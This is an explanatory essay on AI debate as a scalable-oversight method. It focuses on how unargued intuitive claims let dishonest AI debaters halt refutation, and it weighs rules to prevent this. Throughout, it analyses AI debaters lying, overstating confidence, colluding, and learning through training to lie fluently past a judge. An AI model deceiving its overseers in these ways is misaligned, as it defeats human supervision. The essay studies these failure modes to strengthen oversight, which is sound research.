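# Why unargued intuitive claims help dishonest debaters in AI debate, and which rules could prevent it

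## How does AI debate work, and where does the honest side's advantage come from?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that human supervisors cannot settle unaided. Two AI systems argue for their answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one, picks the winner. Training then reinforces the winner's behavior. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on how to give accurate feedback on work too long or difficult for a human to check directly.

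The usual alternative to debate is to train a system on human ratings of its output, but those ratings are only as good as the rater. *Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments at the AI company OpenAI, compares this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist has little reason to be careful, or even right. Debate adds a second expert, who is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes.

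This protects the judge only if an honest debater can offer something that a dishonest one cannot match, usually an argument. But a capable model learns much of what it knows by absorbing patterns in data, and it may reach a correct answer that way without being able to argue for it. It can then make only an intuitive claim, meaning one that a debater presents as known but supports with no argument the judge can follow. A dishonest debater can imitate such a claim effortlessly. How much harm these claims do depends on where the honest side's advantage comes from.

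### The game and its central claim

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

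The judge follows plain-language instructions, such as to favour whichever debater made the most useful true statement. Unlike in a courtroom or a debating society, neither debater has to defend a falsehood. The debate is mainly a training method, and after training the system can give its answer and stop after step 2.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points, objections and replies, and a debate follows a single path down it.

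One path through the tree can give the judge evidence about the rest of it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot evaluate a champion's opening move, because its merit depends on all the games that might follow, but can watch two champions play one game to the end and count the score. If both players are strong, each steers towards the continuations that hurt the other most, so the outcome of that one game is evidence about all the others.

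The comparison carries over to arguments only if strong play favours the truth. The 2018 proposal's central claim is that it does: in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question, to be settled separately for each setting. Where it holds, they hope that both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every state in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone.

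Two judging rules make lying risky. Under the first, a debater needs to find a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, however many there are, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. Under the second, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) highlights, the judge automatically votes against a debater caught in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than truths under best play, it follows that a debater playing optimally will never lie. But this assumes that lies get caught, which requires the opponent to know that the statement is false and be able to show this to a judge who knows less than either debater.

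### Counting primes

Arithmetic gives a clear example of a lie that a debater can't hide. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to some very large number. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes.

Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. The judge can check without help that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is false, at least one of the counts must be false too, because two true counts would add up to the true total. Bob points to a false one. Alice then has to split that half into two quarters of the original range and give a count for each, and again at least one must be false. They repeat this until the dispute is about a single number, which Alice calls prime or not prime, and the judge tests it.

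Barnes and colleagues give a small version in which the dishonest debater claims nine primes up to 20. There are eight. Their example stops at the range from 6 to 10, and two further splits bring it down to a single number:

| Range in dispute | Dishonest count | True count | How the dishonest debater divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 | 5 in 1–10 (false), 4 in 11–20 (true) |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 in 1–5 (true), 2 in 6–10 (false) |
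| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 6–8 (true), 1 in 9–10 (false) |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime (false), 10 is not (true) |

The judge settles the debate by dividing 9 by 3, which shows that 9 is not prime. A dishonest Alice could choose where to put the extra prime but could not avoid including it somewhere. If Alice is honest, every count Alice gives is true, so Bob has no half with a false count to attack.

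The procedure is also short. Each round halves the range, so a range of 2ⁿ numbers takes n rounds, or about 30 for a billion numbers. When Bob is honest, Bob only needs to know which half has the wrong count and point to it. The structure of the game turns a correct choice into a refutation, so Bob doesn't have to explain why the count is wrong or give the right one.

### The PSPACE theorem, and what it assumes

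Irving and colleagues generalise the example with a theorem from complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can solve the problems in the class P. If a single AI system proposes an answer and H checks it, they can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check even when they are slow to find.

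A debate goes further. Alice can force a win on question q if there is an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, there is a further statement, and so on, that ends with H saying yes:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here ∃ means "there is" and marks Alice's turns, and ∀ means "for every" and marks Bob's. Formulas of this shape, with a number of turns that may itself grow polynomially, cover exactly the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. So for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge with whom a debate gives the right answer if both sides play optimally. Examples include running a simulation for an exponential number of steps, if its state stays small, and playing a board game of limited length perfectly. A judge who can check only small things can therefore supervise debaters who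 are, in a sense, exponentially cleverer.

Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, the judge can check a count over all numbers of up to 400 binary digits by following 400 splits and testing one number. Bob, however, must know the true counts, and the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 2²⁰⁰ steps, a number of 61 digits. No real debater could do that. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call the assumption too strong in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

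A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), counts the bits of the question and transcript that a judge must inspect. For example, a computation might be laid out as a circuit of about a million simple logic gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate. The other either names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs or accepts all the values. The judge reads the name of the gate, which takes 20 bits, then its claimed value and the values of its two inputs, for 23 bits in all. In general, a circuit of s gates needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. The paper also proves that the problems debate can efficiently decide are exactly those for which a logarithmic number of bits is enough. It still assumes all-powerful debaters, so the result does not address the main worry. But it shows that the judge accepts nearly the whole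 transcript unread. The first debater gives no argument for the million gate values, and the judge relies on the fact that the opponent could have named a bad one and did not.

Theorists want such a game to guarantee two properties. Completeness means that an honest debater with a true answer can win, and soundness means that a dishonest debater with a false answer cannot expect to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines these properties precisely. Suppose Alice argues that the answer to x is yes and Bob argues that it is no. V = 1 stands for a verdict of yes, and c and s are fixed numbers with 1 ≥ c > ½ > s ≥ 0.

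- Completeness: if the true answer is yes, an honest Alice secures V = 1 with probability at least c, against every possible Bob.
- Soundness: if the true answer is no, an honest Bob holds the probability of V = 1 down to at most s, against every possible Alice.

The judge in these definitions can put a limited number of simple questions to a human-judgement oracle, which formally represents a human judge. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, c can be 1 and s can be 0. Human judgement is less consistent, and for one protocol with an oracle whose answers vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove c = ⅗ and s = ⅖. Repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. If each run is right with probability ⅗, the majority of 101 independent runs is right about 98% of the time.

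The word "every" makes both conditions demanding, because an honest debater must cope with any lie, including one that took unlimited computation to devise. Some later papers use weaker conditions. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), the conditions cover only opponents with a given limit on running time, and in the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate, the soundness guarantee is that the honest side wins on average.

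### Evidence that a liar cannot fake

These mathematical arguments all end in a fact the judge can check alone, such as that nine is divisible by three or that a gate's output does not match its inputs. Debates about the world also need to end in facts the judge can check. In the 2018 experiments, those facts were the values of individual pixels.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. As the judge, they used an image classifier trained to identify the digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, or from four in a second version. Given random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time with six and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two players saw the whole image and each announced a digit, one true and one false. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, which compared how well the revealed pixels fitted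 the two digits. The honest player won on 88.9% of the test images with six pixels and on 85.2% with four.

The scoring favoured the liar. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, averaging over repeated runs to reduce noise, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. A search procedure, rather than a trained network, chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations against the actual judge, so the results are close to what best play would achieve against that judge.

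A player in this game can choose misleading pixels but cannot invent them. *AI safety via debate* (2018), an OpenAI blog post that accompanied the paper, attributes the honest player's advantage to the contents of the images, since a picture of a 5 probably has more pixels that make a convincing case for 5 than for 6. When the liar did not have to announce a digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest player's success fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This fits the explanation, because a liar who can switch digits partway through commits to less that the pixels can contradict.

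The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass a 5 off as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably an artefact of the rule that players may uncover only non-black pixels. The natural way to refute "it is an 8" is to show a black spot where an 8 would have a white stroke, which the rule forbids. If they are right, the liar did best when the honest player had decisive evidence but could not present it.

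Players in the MNIST game can't make any claims after announcing a digit, so the experiment tests only how they select evidence. A second game allows argument. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a third person, the judge, does not. The debaters may say anything and draw rectangles to show the judge where to look, but each may reveal only one pixel in the whole game. According to OpenAI, any statement could be a lie, but the pixel is guaranteed to be accurate.

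The judge can learn a lot from a debate in which only one pixel may be uncovered, because a debater can assert the colour of any pixel without uncovering it. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it is not, Bob can uncover it and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect conceded the colour. So Alice can describe dozens of pixels, and the judge can believe all of it without seeing an argument or a single pixel. In the sample game, Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle has a cat's green eye at its centre. Bob, who is defending "dog", says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Bob then has to claim more and more green pixels that are not there, until the two disagree about a particular pixel and Alice uncovers it.

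The evidence that honesty wins this game is thin. Irving and colleagues played it informally and report that lying is extremely difficult once the players know what they are doing, but they left formal experiments for later. OpenAI's post adds that they usually restricted how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because making up a detailed lie on the spot is mentally hard. The part of the honest side's advantage that comes from the pixel should carry over to AI systems, but the part that comes from the difficulty of inventing details may well not, because an AI system could make them up much faster than a person.

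Without the pixel, the honest debater has very little advantage. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, where debating whether it came up heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Both debaters have seen the coin, but one says heads and the other, tails, so one of them is lying. Each can copy anything the other says by swapping "heads" and "tails", so neither more rounds nor more intelligent debaters would help.

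### Claims that come without an argument

Debaters give no argument for most of what they say in these games, and often this does no harm. A missing argument matters only when an opponent who objected to the claim would have no way to pursue the objection.

A judge can check some claims directly, such as the colour of a pixel. The paper on prover-estimator debate gives a more practical example, in which one AI system has written a large change to a piece of software and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns a wrong value. The author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to an outside library, and says that the library does not behave as the author supposes. The author cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that it does not match the version in use. The judge settles this last claim by looking up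 the version, without hearing further argument or reading the software. Such claims need no special rule, because a debater who makes a false one lets the opponent win quickly. Problems arise when the judge cannot check the support for a claim, either because the argument is too long to give in full or because there is no argument that the judge could follow.

An honest argument can be too long to check in full. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give an example from their experiments with human debaters, a physics puzzle about icebergs floating in water. They began to write out the honest argument as a tree of subclaims, the smaller claims into which a debater breaks a larger one. After more than 20 entries, they had reached the bottom of only one branch. Each step was meant to be simple enough for a layperson, but there were a great many steps, partly because someone without the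 expert's training couldn't use the expert's shortcuts. Debate is designed to handle such long arguments by following only one path through the tree, which the opponent chooses. But if neither debater can tell which path contains the flaw, the opponent's failure to object is no evidence that the argument is sound, and a false conclusion can stand. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues offers a partial solution. In its protocols, an honest debater needs only polynomial computing power, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the reasoning. However, the debater must be able to produce the whole chain of reasoning in a form that people could check, given enough time.

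Sometimes no such chain exists, though it is easy to overestimate how often, since a judge can follow many arguments without understanding their subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over category theory, a very abstract part of mathematics. Both debaters accept that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, but one of them denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that the denial conflicts with the claims both debaters accept.

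Debate can sometimes settle claims that rest on large amounts of data, too. If the debaters disagree about an average over a huge set of measurements, they can proceed as with the prime count, stating averages for smaller and smaller subsets until they disagree about a single measurement. Irving and colleagues note that this works only if the judge understands how the subsets are specified and the debaters can compute over them.

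Some knowledge has a basis that nobody can lay out in a debate. Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and generalising from data, and they say that debate is aimed at the first. In the discussion beneath their post, Barnes gives an example from physics. Someone who has worked through many problems may feel that one way of setting up a new problem will turn out messy and another clean. This feeling may be an excellent guide, and it may be the only sign that an opponent's argument is wrong. But it is hard to justify in a debate, and Barnes thinks debate probably does not work very well for supervising this sort of knowledge. Letting debaters read each other's internal states would not remove the difficulty. Irving and colleagues suggest that it would make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute."

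Barnes and colleagues met a milder version of this problem when they tried a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos established what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation for it. The team decided to avoid questions of that type, saying that they neither expected nor required debate to work when a debater has empirical evidence but no idea of the reason. Those debaters could at least have shown the judge a video, whereas a model whose belief comes from millions of training examples can seldom identify the examples behind it, let alone show them to the judge.

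## Why does accepting "I just know this" help a liar?

A judge could simply take such a debater's word for it. The case against doing so is short enough to set out as premises:

1. A statement tells the judge something only if debaters are more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false.
2. A debater can say "I just know this" about a false claim as easily as about a true one.
3. Training rewards winning, so debaters come to say it whenever saying it helps them win.
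4. So once training has taken effect, hearing it tells the judge nothing about whether the claim is true.

When a debater says "I just know this", the judge hears only that sentence, and a liar who invented the hunch could say the same thing. This is a problem even if the honest debater does know, and its hunches are right nineteen times out of twenty.

The first premise is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds:

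odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement | claim true) / P(statement | claim false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the odds stay where they were, however expert the speaker sounds.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the second premise with an example in which both sides end up saying the same thing. The question is whether RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography, is a product of smaller primes. The honest debater shows that it is, using a test that detects such numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without getting closer to factoring the number, which neither side can do. It can only reply that its own argument is good, so the other one must contain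 a mistake. The dishonest debater says the same about the honest proof. Barnes and Christiano concede that the honest side might persuade a judge here that its proof is easier to check. In their physics debates they saw no similar way for the honest side to win, and they note that the honest debater's reason for trusting its own side may be "an intuition based on seeing many examples".

The argument depends most on the third premise, because "I just know this" would mean something again if the debater never asserted falsehoods. Economists have worked out what happens to the meaning of words when speakers choose them only for their effect.

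### Words that cost nothing

A message is cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and could send it whatever the facts were. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that matters to both. The paper shows that the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

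Wolitzky's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024) work through a case in which the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to guess the number, and the sender wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. From a single message, the receiver can then learn at most whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the sender wants the guess to be too high by b, the dividing point is ½ − 2b. At b = ¼ it reaches zero, and the message reveals nothing. Cheap talk is informative to the extent that the two parties want the same thing.

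A debater with an answer to defend wants the same verdict whether or not the answer is true. Wolitzky lists a sender who always prefers the same one of two actions among the cases where every equilibrium is uninformative. If "I just know this" gave a better chance of winning than some other message, the debater would send it for true and false claims alike, so the judge couldn't use it to tell them apart.

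Competition between two debaters doesn't necessarily make up for this. Wolitzky shows that a receiver can sometimes get the truth out of two biased advisers by doing something they both dislike whenever their reports differ. A debate judge can't do this, because any verdict that hurts Alice helps Bob. If the payoffs were changed so that both could win or lose together, the game would no longer be zero-sum, and Irving and colleagues warn that debaters in such a game could collude on lies that sound consistent.

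No other judging rule solves this problem, and the unrevealed coin is only the simplest case of it. Suppose the judge starts undecided and can check nothing. Alice and Bob then have the same statements to choose from, and the same rewards, whether Alice's answer is true or false. The game is therefore the same in both cases, and under best play Alice wins with the same probability, v. If Alice's answer is true half the time, the judge is right with probability ½v + ½(1 − v), which is always ½. Longer debates and cleverer rules change v but don't make the judge more accurate.

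Biased speakers can sometimes be believed, but not about who is right in a debate. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* shows that an expert with fixed preferences can still make credible comparisons. In Wolitzky's version, a seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller gains nothing by naming the worse good, so the buyer can believe a statement about which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from ½ to ⅔. Similarly, a debater might truthfully say which of two hunches is stronger if either would help it equally. But the judge has to decide who is right, and the debater always wants the judge to pick its side.

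### What a little evidence changes

The outcome is very different when speakers can withhold evidence but not fake it. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1986 result by Milgrom and Roberts that all the facts come out if, whatever they are, some speaker wants them known. A debate in which one side is right always has such a speaker.

The speakers also don't need to prove everything. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied speakers who can prove only some of what they claim. They found that a decision maker who knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict can reach correct conclusions with surprisingly little proof. In their earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), they had trials, lobbying and political debates in mind. The 1995 result explains why a debater in the cat-and-dog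 game could describe dozens of pixels with only one to uncover. Experiments with AI debaters seem to fit this pattern. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that debate can beat a single AI adviser when debaters present passages from a text hidden from the judge, and that later experiments in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains.

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) describes a small model in which a listener must choose between two outcomes. Five facts bear on the choice. Each favours one outcome, and the right outcome is the one that at least three facts favour. Both debaters know all five facts, and the listener knows none. A debater can reveal only facts that favour its own side and cannot misstate them. If one debater could reveal three facts, that would settle the matter, so the model allows only two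 facts in the whole debate.

The five facts have 32 possible combinations. If one debater reveals both facts, the best possible rule gives the wrong outcome in 4 of them. If the debaters reveal one fact each at the same time, the best rule gives 5 wrong outcomes, counting a coin toss as half. If one debater reveals a fact and the other then responds with a second, the best rule gives 3, so two facts chosen by people with opposite interests are nearly as good as all five.

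If the debaters can lie, each can claim any of the five facts in all 32 cases, so the game is always the same, as it was for Alice and Bob. Each debater deserves to win in 16 of the cases, so the listener can expect 16 mistakes, as many as from tossing a coin. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that in their model the debaters' preferences stay fixed while their available moves vary with the facts. All of the listener's information comes from that variation.

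*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from evidence that can't be faked to lies that take no effort and carry no penalty. Intuitive claims start at the second end, so a rule for admitting them has to make false claims harder to produce than true ones, or penalize them more.

### The stopping move

An intuitive claim does harm when the rules let a debater use it in place of an argument. Otherwise it looks useless but harmless, because the judge can ignore it.

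*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes recursive debate, in which the debaters keep breaking the disputed claim into smaller ones. Its model has two oracles. One represents human judgement, and the other represents the heuristics an AI system has learned. The second can answer questions on which the first returns "I don't know". The model assumes that a debater can unpack every heuristic answer into a longer series of steps that a human could judge. Alice writes out a computation that relies on heuristics, and Bob points to a step. Alice unpacks only that step, Bob points to one of the new steps, and the judge checks it. If the computation has 1,000 steps, and each unpacks into 1,000 more, Alice writes out 2,000 steps instead of a million.

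Suppose Alice is lying and Bob has found the bad step. (Bob may not always be able to, which is the obfuscated arguments problem.) Alice can't unpack the step without exposing the error, but if the rules accept intuitive claims, it doesn't have to. Alice says it learned this from a great many examples and can't break it down further, and the descent ends there. The judge now has an assertion and a denial, and can't tell at this level which is right, so Bob gets nothing for doing everything an honest debater should do.

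The same move would save the author of the faulty software change, who was about to lose because the documentation did not match the library version in use. One step earlier, the author could say, "I have seen a lot of code that calls this library, and I know it behaves this way." The judge would then never look up the version. Likewise, in the prime-counting game, Alice would decline to split a false count.

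A liar can also choose where to say "I just know this". Its argument must contain a false claim at some level, but some versions of that claim sound more plausible than others, and the liar will stop at the most plausible one. An honest debater gains much less from stopping early, because continuing to a checkable fact already helps its case.

A liar who is about to lose also risks nothing by claiming to "just know" something. Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind starts large fights, which make the final score worse on average but improve the chance of a win, and only winning counts. They expect debaters to do the same under a win-or-lose verdict and worry that misleading statements could serve this purpose. They suggest a graded score, so that debaters no longer benefit from gambles that make their average result worse. But this wouldn't deter a debater who is certain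 to lose, because an assertion that might work doesn't make that debater's average result worse.

Saying "I just know this" is hard to forbid because an honest debater sometimes can't explain a claim any further. Under the model's assumptions, an unpacked version of the claim exists, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* allows that it may be far too long for the AI system to produce. To the judge, a debater that has run out of explanations looks the same as one that is hiding an explanation.

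The formal guarantees of debate don't protect against a debater who says "I just know this." *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees, describes such protocols as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. A theorem about one set of permitted moves does not carry over to a game with an extra move, especially if it lets a debater skip the step the proof depends on.

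### A hundred questions

Made-up numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose an honest and a dishonest debater argue over 100 questions. In 70 of the debates, the honest debater can argue for the deciding step, and wins 95% of the time. In the other 30, neither debater has an argument for that step, so the judge guesses.

| Rule | Right on the 70 | Right on the 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
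| Ban intuitive claims | 66.5 | 15 | 81.5 |
| Give an assertion the same weight as an argument | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Let an argument always beat an assertion | 66.5 | 15 | 81.5 |

Under equal weight, the liar makes the stopping move on all 70 arguable questions, because it raises the liar's chance of winning from 5% to 50%. The honest side's arguments are as good as before, but they now count for no more than the liar's word. On the other 30 questions, both sides assert, the assertions cancel out, and the judge guesses as before. The judge therefore gets 31.5 fewer answers right overall.

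The third rule prevents the damage but brings no benefit, because a debater can win with an assertion only when neither side has an argument, and in that case the opponent has an assertion too.

Compromises between these rules do worse than the ban. Suppose an assertion beats an argument 20% of the time. The liar still prefers that to 5%, so the honest side wins 56 of the 70, and the total is 71. In this example, the liar gains by asserting instead of arguing whenever the assertion works more than 5% of the time, and each further percentage point means the judge gets 0.7 fewer questions right.

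A rule can improve on 81.5 only if it helps the judge with the 30. Suppose honest intuitive claims pass some test 90% of the time and false ones pass it 30% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3, so it moves a judge from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1). A failure has a ratio of 10/70, so it would move the same judge to 12.5%.

Suppose the judge tests both debaters' claims on the 30 questions, believes the claim that passes if only one does, and guesses otherwise. If the two results are independent, only the honest claim passes 63% of the time, only the false claim passes 3% of the time, and the other 34% are ties. Guessing gets half the ties right, so the judge is right 80% of the time (63% + 17%), or on 24 questions instead of 15. If arguments still beat assertions on the other 70 questions, the total number of correct answers rises to 90.5.

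A test can be good enough to choose between two hunches and still be far too weak to overrule an argument. If a claim that passed the test could defeat an argument, the liar would use the stopping move on the 70 again and succeed 30% of the time. An honest side relying on its arguments would win 49 of them, and the total would be 73, which is worse than a ban.

The 30% pass rate for false claims also has to hold up after training. A developer who measures it on models that have never encountered the test learns only how well untrained liars do. Once passing the test wins debates, training will favour whatever makes false claims pass. If their pass rate climbs to 60%, a pass raises belief from 50% to only 60%, and if it reaches 90%, a pass leaves belief at 50%. At that point the total falls back to 81.5, which is no worse than under a ban, but a judge who still reads a pass as 75% will be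 overconfident about claims that are right half the time. A proposed rule should therefore be judged by how much more likely a true claim is to pass than a false one when the debater making the false claim has trained against that rule.

### Overclaiming, and pleading ignorance

Win-or-lose scoring makes honest debaters' statements unreliable as well as liars'. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. An honest debater says 98%, and its opponent says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever number turns out closer, the opponent wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98 times in 100. A debater trained to win as often as possible will learn to exaggerate. Likewise, if a claim is 60% likely, a debater who says it is nearly certain would beat one who honestly says 60% six times in ten. So "I'm almost sure" would come to mean only "I think this is more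 likely than not".

Barnes and Christiano propose a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best average score by stating their true probability. But the score can't be calculated until something settles whether the claim was true.

Debaters could also misuse the opposite claim, "I don't know". Irving and colleagues want to allow it, because otherwise debaters would give misleading answers to hard questions, and those answers would look like any others. But they require a debater who says it to argue successfully that the ignorance is justified. If debaters could win just by saying "I don't know", they could do so on every question, and debate would be useless.

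They show how such an argument might go. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes hard to weigh. Their second, cleaner example is a debate about who wins a certain board game under best play, where the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice says the game will go on too long to settle within that limit. They then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. Her plea of ignorance was right if she survives all 100 moves and wrong if Bob wins within them.

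So a plea of ignorance can come with a procedure for the opponent to refute it. "I just know this" has no such procedure, and any rule that allows it would have to supply one. Even for ignorance, Irving and colleagues admit that it is hard to check whether debaters plead it as often as they should. People would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debates became pointless. They might not notice if a debater failed to plead ignorance when it should have and its opponent could not win by pointing this out.

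### Objections

An opponent who knows the truth can contradict a liar, but a bare denial doesn't show the judge which debater is lying. In self-play, both debaters run on the same model, so if one knows that a claim is false, the other probably does too and will say so. A liar can deny a true claim just as easily, so the judge hears Alice assert something and Bob deny it whichever of them is lying.

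*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) makes clear that contradiction also needs a judge who can test the disputed claim. The paper models debate as a zero-sum game that ends with an experiment, meaning something the judge can do to learn about the world directly. In the simplest version, each statement gives the value of one feature of the world, and the judge can verify one feature per debate. The paper leaves lying out of its analysis, reasoning that a lie is a bad move if the opponent can point it out and the judge can then test and penalise it. An opponent can point out a false intuitive claim, but the judge can't test it. Silence is also uninformative without such a test. Bob's failure to dispute a pixel's colour was informative because a false denial could have lost Bob the game. When a false denial carries no penalty, a trained debater has no reason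 to stay silent.

A better objection is to the second premise. Both sides may be equally able to say "I just know this", but perhaps liars say it less convincingly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives some support for this, although its questions were subjective and had no known right answer, so the finding concerns what a model believes and not what is true. If lying does make a debater less convincing, the likelihood ratio is above 1 and the judge can learn something from the delivery. But delivery is then a test like the one in the hundred questions, and it is particularly easy for training to undermine. Every time a hesitant lie loses and a fluent one wins, training pushes debaters towards lying fluently.

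A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that contradictions could be a more reliable sign of lying. The commenter agrees that "I learnt this from many relevant examples in the training data" is a central sort of argument for an AI debater. The example is translation learned from text in only one language, where the commenter suspects a liar would struggle to invent answers that didn't soon contradict one another. That seems plausible for a large, connected body of knowledge, but the judge would have to hear many answers from it. If a liar ends a debate with a single unargued claim, the judge has little to check for contradictions.

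The last objection is that honest assertions may be more common, since debate does not force anyone to lie. Suppose two thirds of debaters would never assert a claim they knew to be false, while the rest would assert anything. Debaters would then make a given claim three times as often when it was true as when it was false, a likelihood ratio of 3. The words "I just know this" would therefore be as informative as passing the 90-to-30 test.

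This reply correctly shows that the third premise is an assumption about what training does, not a law. But it requires the two thirds to stay honest while the judge rewards assertions. If the judge accepts them, a debater that begins to assert falsehoods wins debates it would have lost, and training reinforces the change. The protection is also weakest when the model is not honest to begin with, which is when people most need it. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could arise even without a rule about intuition, in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. If the judge had come to trust unargued claims during the honest period, returning to lying would be easier because the liar would not need an argument.

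## What is lost if intuitive claims are banned?

Under a ban on intuitive claims, the judge gives no weight to any claim that the judge can't check and the debater can't argue for. In the hundred made-up debates, this protected the 70 questions on which the honest side had an argument, but left the judge guessing on the other 30. How much a ban loses in practice depends on how many real questions are like those 30, and on whether debaters who know the answer to a question can usually argue for it. Barnes, Christiano and others tested this with people at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020.

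### Physics debates between people

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. Two people who understood the puzzle stood in for powerful AI systems. One defended the right answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. A judge who knew less physics stood in for the human supervisor. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

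The judges had to be poor at physics but good at reasoning. Workers recruited online often paid little attention, so Barnes and Christiano screened them. A judge had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

The early debates were free text and didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The researchers then imposed a structure in which each debater supports an answer with a few short subclaims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round deals with a single disputed subclaim. The verdict on the last and narrowest dispute decides the whole debate. In a later version, a debater who wants to choose where the debate goes next gives up a small part of its score and recovers it only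 by exposing a mistake there.

These rules dealt with much of the evasion, but the arguments themselves were still a problem. Barnes and Christiano drew them as trees, with each claim supported by the subclaims beneath it, down to leaves simple enough to judge. They filled in less than half of each of two trees for honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. At the leaf where the two sides differed most, one side gave the claim a probability of nearly 100% and the other gave it 96%.

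A difference of about four percentage points in how likely each claim is can be the entire dispute. Suppose a conclusion needs 30 independent claims to hold. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is 97% likely, and if each is 96% likely, it is 29% likely. The judge has to choose between these two estimates by looking at one leaf.

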